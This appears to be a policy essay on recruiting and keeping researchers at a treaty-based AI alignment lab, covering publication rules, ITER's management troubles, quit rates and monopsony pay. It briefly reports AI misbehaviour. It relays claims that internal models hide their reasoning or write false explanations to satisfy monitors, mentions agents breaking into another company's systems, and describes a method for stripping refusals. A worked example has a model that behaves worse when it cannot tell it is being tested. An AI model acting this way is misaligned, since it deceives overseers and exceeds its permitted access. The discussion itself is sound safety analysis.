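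log(salary offered) = person's market value + b × (freedom to do science in the job) + other factors

Stern compared job offers made to the same person, so differences in people's market value did not affect the comparison. He found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid less, including among non-academic offers, but the finding depended on this within-person comparison. An earlier working paper put the discount at about 25%.

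Later research suggests that scientists differ a great deal in how much they value publishing. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about hypothetical jobs. According to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), the median candidate wanted 18% more pay to accept a job that didn't allow publishing, while 24% put no value on publishing. Some candidates wouldn't give up publishing for almost any salary.

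If the 18% applied to the UN salary of $200,000 in the earlier pay example, the lab would have to pay each researcher another $36,000 a year. For 100 people, that is $3.6 million a year, far less than the $54 million needed to match company pay. But candidates who thought they had high ability, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more. In *The Price of Silence*, an earlier study of 1,400 junior life scientists, Sauermann and Roach warn that an employer could save money by hiring people who don't care about publishing but end up with less able staff. They think employers are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish.

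Both surveys asked what people would accept, and people may behave differently when they have a real offer. Pay differences between jobs can also mislead. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that the pay gap between universities and industry shrank from 28% to 13% after allowing for who chooses each career. The remaining 13% doesn't reflect publishing alone, since the two kinds of job differ in many other ways.

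### Whether these results apply to AI

Stern's biologists had no nine-figure job offers, so his percentage is a poor guide to AI pay. Better evidence on what AI researchers do when they change jobs comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which tracked 42,000 of them through US employment records. Those who left universities permanently for industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average, and their earnings rose by 63% relative to similar people who changed jobs within academia. They accepted publishing less, but the extra pay may also have compensated them for losing tenure, or reflected how much companies could afford.

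The researchers who move to industry may also be those who mind secrecy least. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary and access to resources. A treaty lab might therefore meet more resistance to secrecy from university researchers than from company staff. Alignment researchers at companies could also resist it, since many joined to reduce the danger from AI and may want other developers to use their results.

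A paper can lead directly to a job for a junior researcher. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted papers to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. They compared accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had similar scores, which was possible because ICLR makes rejected papers and referees' scores public. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. The six companies don't include OpenAI or Anthropic, so the effect on alignment careers could be quite different.

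If a lab banned publication, its youngest staff would get fewer job offers later, and they would probably know this before applying. Allowing publication would make them easier for companies to find and poach. I think the lab should accept the poaching, because a ban could deter researchers from joining at all.

### Openness at CERN and secrecy at the weapons laboratories

CERN's convention bars military work and requires CERN to make its results public. The publication requirement makes the user system possible. A university can pay a physicist to work on a CERN experiment because it gets papers in return, and a doctoral student can work there and still publish a thesis. This rule is only part of CERN's appeal, since physicists also come for the accelerator.

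Researchers on CERN's large experiments can't publish results until they have been reviewed internally, and their papers carry thousands of names. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed more than 5,000 authors, so readers couldn't tell who had done what. Physicists evidently accept slow collective review and very little individual credit. But besides checking that a result was correct, as CERN's reviewers do, a treaty lab's reviewers would ask whether it was dangerous.

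The American nuclear weapons laboratories keep much of their work secret, and they try to compensate for it. Congress lets them spend a few percent of their budgets on research that their own scientists propose. Much of this research is unclassified, and one of its official purposes is to attract and keep staff. Young scientists can publish from it before deciding whether to move into weapons work. The laboratories also hold classified conferences, where designers can present work to colleagues who can criticise it. Similarly, in 1943 the director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer, held regular colloquia for the scientific staff, although General Groves wanted to keep groups apart.

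The weapons laboratories have kept going for decades, but pay, location and a sense of duty matter too, so this doesn't show how much open research or internal seminars contributed. A treaty lab could still copy both measures cheaply. It might let researchers spend one day a week on openly available models and publish the results with little review, which would suit people who publish to build a career. Those who mainly want their work to be useful might care more about seeing the lab apply a secret result to its own model. Seminars would do more for people who want recognition from their peers.

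### What AI companies publish now

Most researchers a treaty lab would approach aren't fully free to publish today. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing.

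Some of the reported reasons for holding papers back had little to do with safety. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* says DeepMind withheld some papers because the results made Google's own models look weak, and others because they exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Outsiders need this sort of evidence most.

Companies seem to be disclosing less about their best models. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models were the least transparent, with little information available about how companies train them, according to News' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026). Companies still publish alignment research, including Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also released figures on the company's pretraining progress, according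 to Freedom Bunker's repost of other outlets' reporting, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026).

The same article relays a claim by Axios's unnamed sources that the most advanced internal models at OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes hide their reasoning or write false explanations to satisfy human monitors. If true, this is an important alignment result, but outsiders can't test it from an anonymous account.

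Companies also want some control over what outside evaluators publish. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Reuters report, says Anthropic keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators, though the evaluators choose their own methods and conclusions. OpenAI says it usually removes confidential information. OpenAI also changed the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems. The researchers said the main findings remained. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent evaluations.

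Despite these limits, people keep joining the companies. Hashim suggests in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that access to frontier models may tempt outside experts even more than money. A treaty lab with good access and a predictable review process might offer a DeepMind researcher more freedom than they have now, though a university professor would still lose some.

### Which results are risky to publish

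Publishing an evaluation method usually gives away little, and it lets other developers test their own models. The main danger is that somebody trains a model to pass the test without making it safer. The lab can reduce this risk by publishing the method but keeping some of the questions secret. If a test reveals a working way around the safeguards of a model in use, the lab should fix the weakness before publishing the test.

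Findings about a model's internals are harder to judge. They help outsiders look for the same structures in other models, but details such as the number of layers can reveal the model's design. Such findings can also help people remove safeguards. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues showed that they could largely stop open chat models from refusing harmful requests by erasing one pattern in the models' internal activity. This method requires the model's weights, so publication is riskier if a rival might have stolen them.

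The strongest case for secrecy concerns training techniques that make models more capable as well as safer. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to look for ways of getting the same ability from smaller "black boxes", the parts of a model that nobody understands. This could make a model safer, but they warn that other developers could apply the same techniques to the largest existing models and make them much more capable. They would therefore vet research thoroughly before sharing it with anyone else, including researchers from states that signed the treaty.

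Their argument is especially strong if the law limits computation. Suppose a new technique produces the same ability with a tenth of the computing power. Under MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations, anyone who read about it could legally build a model that used to require 10^25. Publishing the technique would have nearly the same effect as raising the limit tenfold. Hausenloy and colleagues want to lower the limit over time, but engineers could probably read the paper before governments agreed on a new limit.

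Secrecy makes less sense if the lab has no monopoly. In the European plan, companies would keep building frontier models, and they couldn't use a safety technique that the lab kept secret. Before publishing a technique, the lab would have to compare how much it would add to safety and to capability, often by guessing. Even a lab with a monopoly would lose corrections and ideas from outsiders if it kept its research secret.

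### A review rule with deadlines

A treaty lab could set a different deadline for each of these kinds of results. The numbers below are suggestions, and no AI lab is known to have tried this exact system.

| Result | Time for review | If reviewers miss the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation method, or work on open models | 14 days | The author may publish |
| Finding about the internals of the lab's models | 45 days | The author may publish |
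| Training technique that also raises capability | 90 days | The case goes to the appeal panel |

Missing a review deadline should have consequences, because security reviewers otherwise have little reason to hurry. Mark Fallon, a former US counterterrorism official, waited nearly eight months for the government to clear his book about torture. But if researchers automatically get permission to publish when a deadline passes, busy reviewers may object just to gain time. Reviewers who object should therefore have to explain in writing how a reader could use the paper to steal weights, defeat safeguards or build a more capable model. Embarrassment to the lab or a member state would not be a valid reason to object.

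An author could appeal to a panel of two researchers elected by the staff, two outside scientists with the necessary access, and a security official. The panel would decide by majority within 30 days. Any decision to withhold a result would expire after a year unless the panel renewed it, since other groups might have discovered the same thing by then.

Governments may each want a veto over publication. Even if each of nine founding governments independently blocked only 5% of papers, the lab could publish just 63% of them (0.95^9).

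### One paper, worked through

Suppose a researcher finds that a pattern of activity appears in the lab's newest model when it recognises a test. When she suppresses the pattern and repeats the test, the model breaks its rules in 11% of trials instead of 2%. She also finds that training with the pattern suppressed produces the same mathematics scores with 30% less computation.

A coordinator splits the researcher's paper into parts so that the rest doesn't have to wait for the most sensitive paragraph. Reviewers clear the testing method within 14 days. The jump from 2% to 11% looks bad for the lab, but the reviewers have no right to remove it. They ask her to leave out details that would reveal the model's design. She agrees and repeats the analysis on an open model so that readers can check it themselves. The paper comes out on day 45, much sooner than it would have under DeepMind's reported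 embargo.

On day 90 the reviewers decide to withhold the training technique. Because it cuts the computation needed by 30%, a developer at the legal limit could use it to build a model that previously required about 1.4 times the limit (1 ÷ 0.7). The researcher appeals, arguing that other people will soon find the technique anyway, but the panel upholds the decision on day 120. The panel also keeps any mention of the technique out of the public paper, because a capable rival could learn a lot just from knowing that it works.

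A researcher who can't publish a technique can still present it at an internal seminar. The lab could also publish a hash of the full paper, a short code computed from the file, so that she could later prove she had the result first. Her next employer couldn't judge the quality of the work from a hash, so the lab should let a senior colleague describe it in a reference letter without explaining the method.

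## Managing the organisation so that people stay

A researcher who accepts a treaty lab's pay, vetting and publication rules may still leave if nobody there can make a decision. The best evidence on this comes from ITER, the fusion project in southern France. Seven members run it under a treaty: the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER has had repeated management crises, but few of its staff leave.

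### How ITER divides authority

A central organisation assembles ITER's reactor. The members supply about 90% of it as parts, in place of cash, according to a lecture at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). Each member provides its share through a domestic agency. These agencies have their own staff and budgets and sign their own contracts with industry (ITER Organization, *2023 ITER Annual Report*). The ITER Council, which represents all seven members, appoints the director-general and approves the central budget.

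An engineer at the centre who finds a fault in a part therefore can't order the manufacturer to fix it unless the domestic agency agrees, and the agency may object to the cost. Bernard Bigot, then director-general, described the effects in *Nuclear physics pull together for fusion*, a 2015 comment in *Nature*. Europe was then due to make seven of the nine sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the hot fuel, and South Korea the other two. The manufacturers used different techniques and tolerances, and changing one part forced changes to others. Bigot wrote that the resulting negotiations had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros.

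### The 2013 assessment and Bigot's reforms

The ITER treaty requires an outside review of management every two years. William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 review. The reviewers warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) reports that they called ITER's leadership weak. They also found that central staff didn't think their own success depended on the domestic agencies' success.

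ITER never published the reviewers' full report, but its summary leaked. *How to Manage Such a Complex Program* (Claessens, 2020) quotes their opinion that an academic culture had led to "protracted debates", that many of the best ideas went unheard, and that key decisions lacked ownership. The reviewers were experienced outsiders, but they didn't measure how many people had left because of these problems.

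The review made 11 recommendations, including replacing the director-general and, according to Fusion Power Associates, setting a realistic schedule and simplifying the bureaucracy. The Council approved reforms in response to all 11 in February 2014. A 2011 review had raised many of the same problems without much effect. This time an American senator was threatening to eliminate the $150 million the US government had requested for ITER.

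Nationality had affected appointments from the start. The first two directors-general were Japanese, because Japan had received the right to name the first as consolation for losing the site to Europe, and the partners then extended that right to the second. The second, Osamu Motojima, said he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified people to key posts. The Council's chairman replied that Motojima had been free to do so but hadn't always resisted political pressure. In either account, a good engineer could be denied a promotion because of their nationality.

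Bigot took over in March 2015. According to Physics Today's *New ITER head is confident the fusion energy project will succeed*, he told the Council that he would fill top posts on merit, and he needed its approval only for his two deputies. He also created a board on which he and the heads of the domestic agencies could settle disputes. In 2016 the Department of Energy's *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* recommended that the US stay in ITER for two more years, on condition of continued progress and further reforms. Bigot had evidently restored some confidence without changing the treaty.

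### Complaints and a halt to assembly

The worst complaints about working conditions concerned Fusion for Energy, the EU's domestic agency in Barcelona. The European Parliament held a hearing after an employee's suicide in 2021. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reports that the agency's director acknowledged that a survey had identified excessive workload as a risk factor. He said the agency's yearly work had doubled from €500 million to €1 billion since he joined in 2016. A spokesperson said the survey was not specifically linked to the suicide. A union representative wanted staff who testified to be protected from retaliation.

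The agency's own survey therefore supports the claim of overwork. Nobody has established publicly that working conditions caused the death. The dispute has continued, and in January 2026 the union Renouveau & Démocratie (2026) accused managers of being unwilling or unable to resolve the agency's crisis.

At ITER, some complaints were about how Bigot used his new authority. Claessens (2022) writes that Bigot dismissed him after 23 days in office, without any cause recognised in his contract, and told him that his competence wasn't the reason. This is one side's account, but Claessens also notes that the International Labour Organization's tribunal, which hears staff disputes at many international bodies, ruled against ITER in several cases. Such bodies usually have immunity from national courts, so the tribunal is their employees' main independent protection.

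In January 2022, the French nuclear regulator stopped ITER from starting to weld the vessel's sections together. Its concerns included radiation shielding and the load on the building's foundations. ITER had also found some misaligned surfaces and cracked cooling pipes. Workers had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lift out a module they had already installed, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor* (2026). These defects are well documented, unlike some of the claims about management.

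Bigot died in May 2022, and Pietro Barabaschi succeeded him that October. For almost two more years, staff worked without a credible completion date. Barabaschi also had trouble finding out what earlier engineers had learned. He says in *World's Biggest Fusion-Energy Project Searches for Lost Memory* (Tirone, 2023) that fusion scientists manage knowledge better than engineers, partly because the scientists publish. An alignment lab that lets researchers publish would likewise lose less knowledge when they leave.

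### A better plan, then job cuts

In July 2024 Barabaschi announced a new schedule, which moved the start of experiments from 2025 to 2034. The European Court of Auditors expected it to cost the EU another €4.2 billion, according to Nuclear Engineering International. ITER tracks its progress with an index:

schedule performance = value of work completed ÷ value of work planned by that date

This index was about 0.6 before 2023 and has been above 1.0 since, according to an account of the turnaround from Les Rencontres Économiques, a French economic forum. A more realistic plan would raise the index even if nobody worked any faster. But ITER also completed more than twice as much work in 2025, by value, as in any year before 2023. On 30 July 2026 it announced that it had installed the sixth of nine reactor modules nearly six months early.

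The next day, ITER told some staff they were losing their jobs. Three unions give their account in Renouveau & Démocratie's *Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026* (2026). Several members were expected to pay less cash than planned, and Barabaschi told staff to prepare for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of ITER's income. He expected to cut 6–8% of posts, or roughly 65 to 87 people.

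ITER's labour costs were €191 million in 2025, so those 8% cuts would save about €15 million a year, less than a tenth of the shortfall. ITER planned to make most of its savings by deferring other work.

The unions say the Council weakened the staff's protections just before the cuts. It lowered the maximum severance payment from 12 months' pay to eight. It also shortened the notice period, from six months to four in the unions' detailed comparison of the rules, but from nine to three elsewhere in the same letter. People with at least 12 years' service lost a third of their combined notice and severance. Only months earlier, some had signed contracts running to 2030. The letters of 22 July gave staff five working days to respond and didn't identify the posts ITER intended to abolish.

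The unions are a party to this dispute, but they give dates and article numbers that ITER could easily contradict if they were wrong. Their claim that managers targeted expensive employees is much weaker, since it rests on unnamed reports. ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026), the official account of the meeting that ordered the cuts, praises the project's progress and doesn't mention the cuts.

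A treaty lab could lose researchers in the same way if its members stopped funding it, however well the researchers worked. It could limit this risk by fixing each person's severance terms when they join and keeping a year's salaries in reserve. For 100 researchers on the UN salary in the earlier pay example, the reserve would be $20 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of data centres.

### What quit rates mean

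Sixty people, or 5.5% of staff, left ITER in 2025, according to ITER Organization's *2025 Report on Human Resources* (2026). The departure rate was 7.0% in 2022, the year of the halt, and about 5% in the following two years. Applications rose from 1,850 in 2024 to 3,386 in 2025, when ITER hired 58 newcomers.

These figures suggest that bad management doesn't drive ITER's staff out in large numbers. But staff may stay even when they're unhappy. Their average age is nearly 48, and 78% have at least one dependent child, so moving is difficult. Their pay is tax-free, and few other employers build reactors of this kind. Alignment researchers are often younger and have many more offers, so the same frustrations could cause far more of them to leave.

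If a constant share q of the staff quits each year, the share of a starting group that remains after t years is:

share remaining = (1 − q)^t

The table applies this to a lab with 100 research posts. The third column gives the chance that a team of five loses nobody in three years, if each person decides independently whether to leave. The last column assumes that every replacement takes 169 days to start work, as in the earlier example of a full US vetting process.

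| Yearly quit rate | Still there after three years | Team of five intact after three years | Posts empty during vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5%, as at ITER in 2025 | 84% | 43% | 2 to 3 |
| 10% | 73% | 21% | 4 to 5 |
| 25% | 42% | 1% | 11 to 12 |

Even at 10% turnover, most long projects would lose somebody and need to carry on. Colleagues often leave together, which makes a given team more likely to lose nobody, but does more damage to the teams that do lose people because they lose several at once.

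AI companies fall between the last two rows. In a 2025 report on technology jobs, the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a constant rate, about 11% left Anthropic each year and 18% left OpenAI (1 − √0.80 and 1 − √0.67). These figures cover all kinds of employees and predate Meta's recruiting drive of summer 2025. Nobody appears to publish a rate for alignment researchers, who may leave for different reasons.

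### Why alignment researchers leave

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised fifth, though the amount the team received is not public.

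People have left for various reasons since then. A treaty lab's managers could do nothing about family reasons like Irving's, and little about fear of where AI is heading, which led Engels to leave Google DeepMind. They would have more control over broken promises of the kind Leike described.

A lab structured like ITER could easily make promises of that kind. If each member government controlled the lab's data centres on its own territory, a director might promise an interpretability team a tenth of the computing power and then need several governments' permission to deliver it. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning, but if the lab had a monopoly, researchers like him would have nowhere comparable to go.

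Managers also need to find out why people leave. In May 2024, Vox reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their vested shares if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. According to the unions, ITER's redundancy letters forbade recipients to discuss them with most outsiders. Rules like these may protect an organisation's reputation for a while, but they also mean that its council learns about problems late, if at all.

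### Separating the treaty from the machine

ITER's cracked pipes and misaligned steel are problems of building a huge, unfamiliar machine. CERN had similar trouble with the Large Hadron Collider, which opened years late and over budget. Nine days after the first beam in September 2008, a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets and shut the collider down for more than a year. Yet CERN, which is also a treaty organisation, has a much steadier record than ITER.

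CERN and ITER divide authority very differently. CERN's member states pay mostly in cash, and its own managers control the design of the accelerator and most of the contracts. Some parts of the collider came from other countries, so contributions in kind can work if the centre can decide how to fix them. Like ITER, CERN hires many people on fixed-term contracts at first, which suggests that such contracts alone don't do serious damage. They are more of a problem when staff doubt that the members will keep paying. But CERN has had decades of practice, while ITER is building its first machine, so governance probably explains only part of the difference between them.

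An AI lab would avoid most of ITER's engineering problems, since it could buy its chips from established suppliers. It would have ITER's treaty problems only if its members copied ITER's arrangements. The simplest precaution is to collect contributions in cash and give the director control of all the computers, wherever they are. The lab's council could approve the director and deputies, as ITER's did under Bigot, and leave other appointments to them. Disputes between teams should go to one manager, who must decide by a deadline, because testers and model builders who answer to different governments would have strong reasons to blame each other.

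The account from Les Rencontres Économiques attributes ITER's recovery mainly to better management of interfaces, the places where parts meet, and of margins, the slack that absorbs errors. For an alignment team, the most useful slack is spare computing power. A lab could reserve a tenth of its capacity for unplanned experiments, such as checking a strange result before a model's release. Leaders under pressure to finish the next model would be tempted to take it, so only the head of alignment should be able to approve its use.

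A director with this much control could also abuse it. A bad director might first dismiss the researchers who report that a model is dangerous, and a tribunal ruling two years later would come too late to help them or anyone else. The lab should therefore keep paying dismissed researchers until an independent panel has heard their case, and let them explain their concerns to the Council in the meantime.

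## Working out the effect of being the only legal employer

If a treaty banned frontier AI everywhere else, the lab would become the only legal employer for anyone who wanted to work on the most capable models. Economists call a market with a single employer a monopsony. The employer can hold down pay because its workers have nowhere similar to go. But alignment researchers would still have other ways to earn a living, and the best of them would probably have the most, so a ban might not solve the lab's staffing problem.

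### How a sole employer holds down pay

Suppose the lab pays 100 researchers $200,000 each, the UN salary in the earlier pay example, and wants to hire one more. Everyone willing to work for $200,000 already works there, so it has to offer more. If it has a single pay scale, it must also give the other 100 the same raise. The size of the raise depends on the elasticity of labour supply, e, which is the percentage by which the number of researchers willing to work there grows when pay rises by 1%.

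If e is 2, the lab must raise pay by 0.5%, or $1,000 a year, to attract 1% more people. The extra researcher costs about $201,000 in salary and another $100,000 in raises for everyone else, or roughly $300,000. The lab will hire that person only if their work is worth at least that much. Economists call the value that one more worker adds the marginal product. When the lab stops hiring, its researchers earn about $200,000 for work worth $300,000, or 67% of their marginal product. In general:

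pay = marginal product × e ÷ (1 + e)

If e is 4, a raise of $500 is enough. The extra researcher then costs about $250,000, and pay is 80% of marginal product.

Caldwell, Dube and Naidu (2026), in *Monopsony Makes it Big*, collected 73 studies that estimated e for individual employers. The median estimate was 1.9, and the middle half ran from 1.2 to 3.7. By the formula, that range puts pay at 55% to 79% of marginal product. So even firms with many competitors seem to have some monopsony power. Caldwell and her co-authors think the main reason is probably that jobs differ in ways other than pay, and workers disagree about which jobs they prefer. None of the studies they describe in detail covers alignment researchers.

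Workers at an ordinary firm can leave for a competitor, but a sole employer loses people only when they give up that kind of work. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reports typical labour supply elasticities of 2 to 6 for a single firm and 0.5 to 5 for a whole labour market. The second range would put a sole employer's pay anywhere from 33% to 83% of marginal product, which is too wide to be much use for budgeting.

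A second legal lab would raise researchers' pay considerably. In a standard model of a few large employers, each employer's labor supply elasticity equals the market's elasticity divided by that employer's share of the workforce. If the market's elasticity is 2, a single lab pays 67% of marginal product, while two equal labs each face an elasticity of 4 and pay 80%. Experiments by Caldwell and Oehlsen support the general idea. They offered Uber drivers 10% to 50% more per trip for a week, and those who could also drive for Lyft responded significantly more strongly.

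Caldwell and colleagues cite research by Bassier and Manning in which the elasticity was 1 to 2 in the short run but 4 to 6 in the long run, because people need time to find other jobs. A lab that worsened its terms just after the ban might lose few researchers in the first year and many over the next five, and its managers could easily mistake the few early departures for a sign of loyalty.

### Where the formula misleads

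A treaty lab wouldn't try to maximise profit, and the formula can give absurd answers for public employers. After a 1990 law raised nurses' pay at some American veterans' hospitals, Staiger and colleagues found that the number of nurses hardly grew, and they estimated an elasticity of 0.1. Under the formula, that would mean the nurses earned 9% of their marginal product. But the estimate assumes that the hospitals hired every suitable nurse willing to work there, which isn't true if they had a fixed budget. The formula would be just as hard to apply to a treaty lab with a fixed number of posts.

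Since governments would set the pay scale, researchers would be more likely to notice the lab's power in their working conditions than in their pay. A monopsonist acting in its own interest will worsen conditions as well as pay, as Caldwell and colleagues point out. The lab might leave salaries alone but let publication reviews drag on, or take computing time from alignment research to use on the next model.

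Worse terms would also drive out a larger share of the best researchers than of the rest. Suppose 80 of the lab's 100 researchers have few alternatives and an elasticity of 1.5, while the 20 most senior have many alternatives and an elasticity of 5. If the lab cuts everyone's pay by 10%, it loses 12 of the 80 and 10 of the 20. The senior group shrinks from a fifth of the staff to about an eighth. These elasticities are invented, but the problem arises wherever the best people are also the most mobile.

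The lab could instead negotiate pay with each researcher separately. Pay would then fall between the value of the researcher's best alternative and their marginal product. This would suit a famous researcher with a standing offer from a trading firm, but would be much worse for someone whose skills are useful only on frontier models.

### What researchers could do instead

The MAGIC plan would leave plenty of AI work that people could legally do elsewhere. Hausenloy and colleagues would permit narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection. They also suggest two limits on computation, and developers could train models between the two under government oversight. They expect alignment research to continue outside MAGIC, on problems such as interpretability and mathematical proofs that a system will stay within bounds. In some versions of the plan, MAGIC would give outsiders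 remote access to computing power.

Nobody appears to have surveyed alignment researchers about what they would do under a ban, so the table gives rough guesses for the 20 candidates in the earlier hiring example who were senior enough to lead a team. Most would have several options.

| Option under a worldwide ban | Could take it, out of 20 (guess) | Main sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow or smaller AI systems at a company | 19 | Access to frontier models |
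| University or non-profit research on permitted models | 15 | Frontier models and much of their pay |
| Finance or other technical work | 14 | Alignment research |
| Founding or joining a start-up | 10 | A secure income and frontier models |
| Living on stock from an earlier job | 8 | Their career, if they stop research |
| Frontier work in a state outside the treaty | 3 | Home, and perhaps a safe return |

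The first two options matter most for recruiting, because many people could take them and keep doing related research. Researchers who think safety methods can be developed on smaller models might lose little by refusing to join the lab, while those who think the dangerous behaviour appears only in the largest models would have to give up nearly all the work they care about. The ban would therefore tend to attract researchers who hold the second view, making it harder to recruit a varied staff.

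Some researchers could retire early on their stock. A researcher who sold four years of the stock in the earlier pay example would have about $2 million after tax. Spending 4% of this a year, a common rule of thumb for retirement, would provide $80,000. But they would need to sell before the ban, which would presumably make companies that depend on frontier development less valuable. Researchers who sold in time could afford to turn the lab down, and those who didn't might resent the treaty for making them poorer.

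Other jobs might also become harder to get. The four companies Glass.ai studied had more than 11,000 employees. If the ban led the companies to dismiss even a tenth of them, over a thousand people would be looking for work at once. Many would look in finance or narrower AI, where alignment researchers would have to compete with strong engineers for jobs.

### Whether a ban makes hiring easier

A ban would remove most of the pay gap. In the earlier pay example, the four-year gap would shrink from $2.16 million to $160,000 if company stock became worthless and the researcher could still earn the same salary elsewhere. A trading firm could offer a few people far more, but the lab would no longer have to bid against several AI companies for every researcher.

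The lab would also lose fewer people while they waited for clearance. In the vetting example, a monthly loss of 5% left 54 of 100 recruits after 243 days. If the ban cut this rate to 2%, 69 would be left. And since the lab would have the only legal frontier models, it could honestly tell interpretability researchers that there was no better place to study such models.

The drawback is that researchers would have to trust one employer for as long as they work at the frontier. If a researcher has a 5% chance each year of a serious falling-out with management, the chance of at least one over ten years is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Today such a person can often move to a rival, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. After a ban, one bad relationship with a director could end their work on frontier models, and MAGIC's non-compete clauses might also keep them out of the most similar jobs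 that are still legal.

Careful candidates would consider this before joining, so the ban could deter those who most value being able to object. It would probably still raise the number of applicants, but its effect on their quality is harder to predict, because the researchers most willing to risk a conflict with management may also be the ones a safety lab most needs.

### Leaving and speaking up

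In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman describes two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he calls exit, or complain, which he calls voice. Exit works indirectly, because managers notice they are losing members or customers and look for the cause. With voice, people can complain to the managers, the managers' superiors, or anybody willing to listen.

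At a treaty lab, these audiences would be the director, the council of member states and the public. MAGIC's secrecy agreements would make it a crime to tell the public anything classified, so a researcher with a classified complaint would depend on the director and the council.

People can be less inclined to complain when leaving is easy. Hirschman suggests that Americans may conform more than outsiders expect because they can so easily move away from trouble that they have little reason to stay and argue. By this reasoning, researchers with no other frontier lab to join would have a stronger reason to speak up, and the lab might learn more from them.

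But a ban might also give researchers' complaints less weight, even though it would give them more reason to complain. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats voice as a way for members to get a share of what everyone gains when nobody leaves. Suppose a researcher's resignation would cost the lab $500,000, and a change of policy costing $100,000 would prevent it. The lab and the researcher can bargain over the $400,000 difference. If the lab knows the researcher can't realistically leave, it has no resignation to prevent and can ignore the complaint.

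Hirschman later wrote that he had assumed exit (leaving an organization) usually involved no sacrifice unless people felt loyal, while voice (trying to change it from within) took time and effort. He considered this reasoning sound for normal times. At a lab with a monopoly, researchers would often lose more through exit than through voice, because leaving would end their careers at the frontier.

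Outsiders would also learn less from resignations. SignalFire found that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for two years and OpenAI kept 67%. This comparison is informative partly because the companies do similar work. If the only lab kept 67%, outsiders couldn't tell whether its managers were bad or the work was exhausting. They also couldn't see whether a researcher who left over safety found better practices elsewhere.

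The lab's managers might even be glad to see critics go. Washington Monthly quotes Hirschman's observation that those who run a "lazy monopoly" may want to give troublesome people a limited way out. Its example is incompetent public schools, which lost their most demanding parents to private ones. A treaty lab could similarly offer generous early retirement to researchers who keep asking difficult questions. The council should therefore find out who takes such offers and interview them privately.

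Leaving would be a weak form of protest, so researchers who stayed would need more protection. A rule against dismissing whistleblowers wouldn't be enough, because a lab could keep someone employed but cut off their access to its models. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that the board reviewing federal dismissals couldn't judge whether an agency had been right to deny a clearance. A treaty lab's whistleblower rules should cover clearances, model access and computing power, and someone outside the director's control should enforce them.

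Tenure would help too, though giving it to everyone would fill lab jobs with people who had stopped doing good work. The lab could offer it to a few senior safety researchers and arrange university posts for others to return to. A guaranteed university post would also strengthen a researcher's position inside the lab, because they could resign and still have a job.

### Sole employers in the past

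American nuclear weapons work is a fairly close precedent. After 1946 the government controlled bomb design by law, but physicists whose skills were useful elsewhere could still leave. Many of the senior scientists at Los Alamos went back to universities after the war, and some, including Hans Bethe, returned as consultants. Good academic jobs made this part-time work possible.

The United States also chose not to rely on one design laboratory. Edward Teller left Los Alamos in 1951 after quarrelling with its leaders over the hydrogen bomb. He and Ernest Lawrence persuaded the government to open a second laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952. Livermore's first two test devices failed badly the next year, but it later designed the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile. Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, it has relied partly on scientists at the two laboratories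 to check each other's judgements about ageing weapons. Alignment researchers have a similar problem, because they can't safely test a dangerous model by releasing it.

Livermore gave Teller somewhere to go when he was dissatisfied with Los Alamos, but he wanted a more aggressive weapons programme, not a safer one. A second treaty lab could likewise attract people who thought the first was too cautious. Its founders would need to set the same capability limits for both labs, so that a researcher who moved to get away from a bad manager would still have to follow the safety rules.

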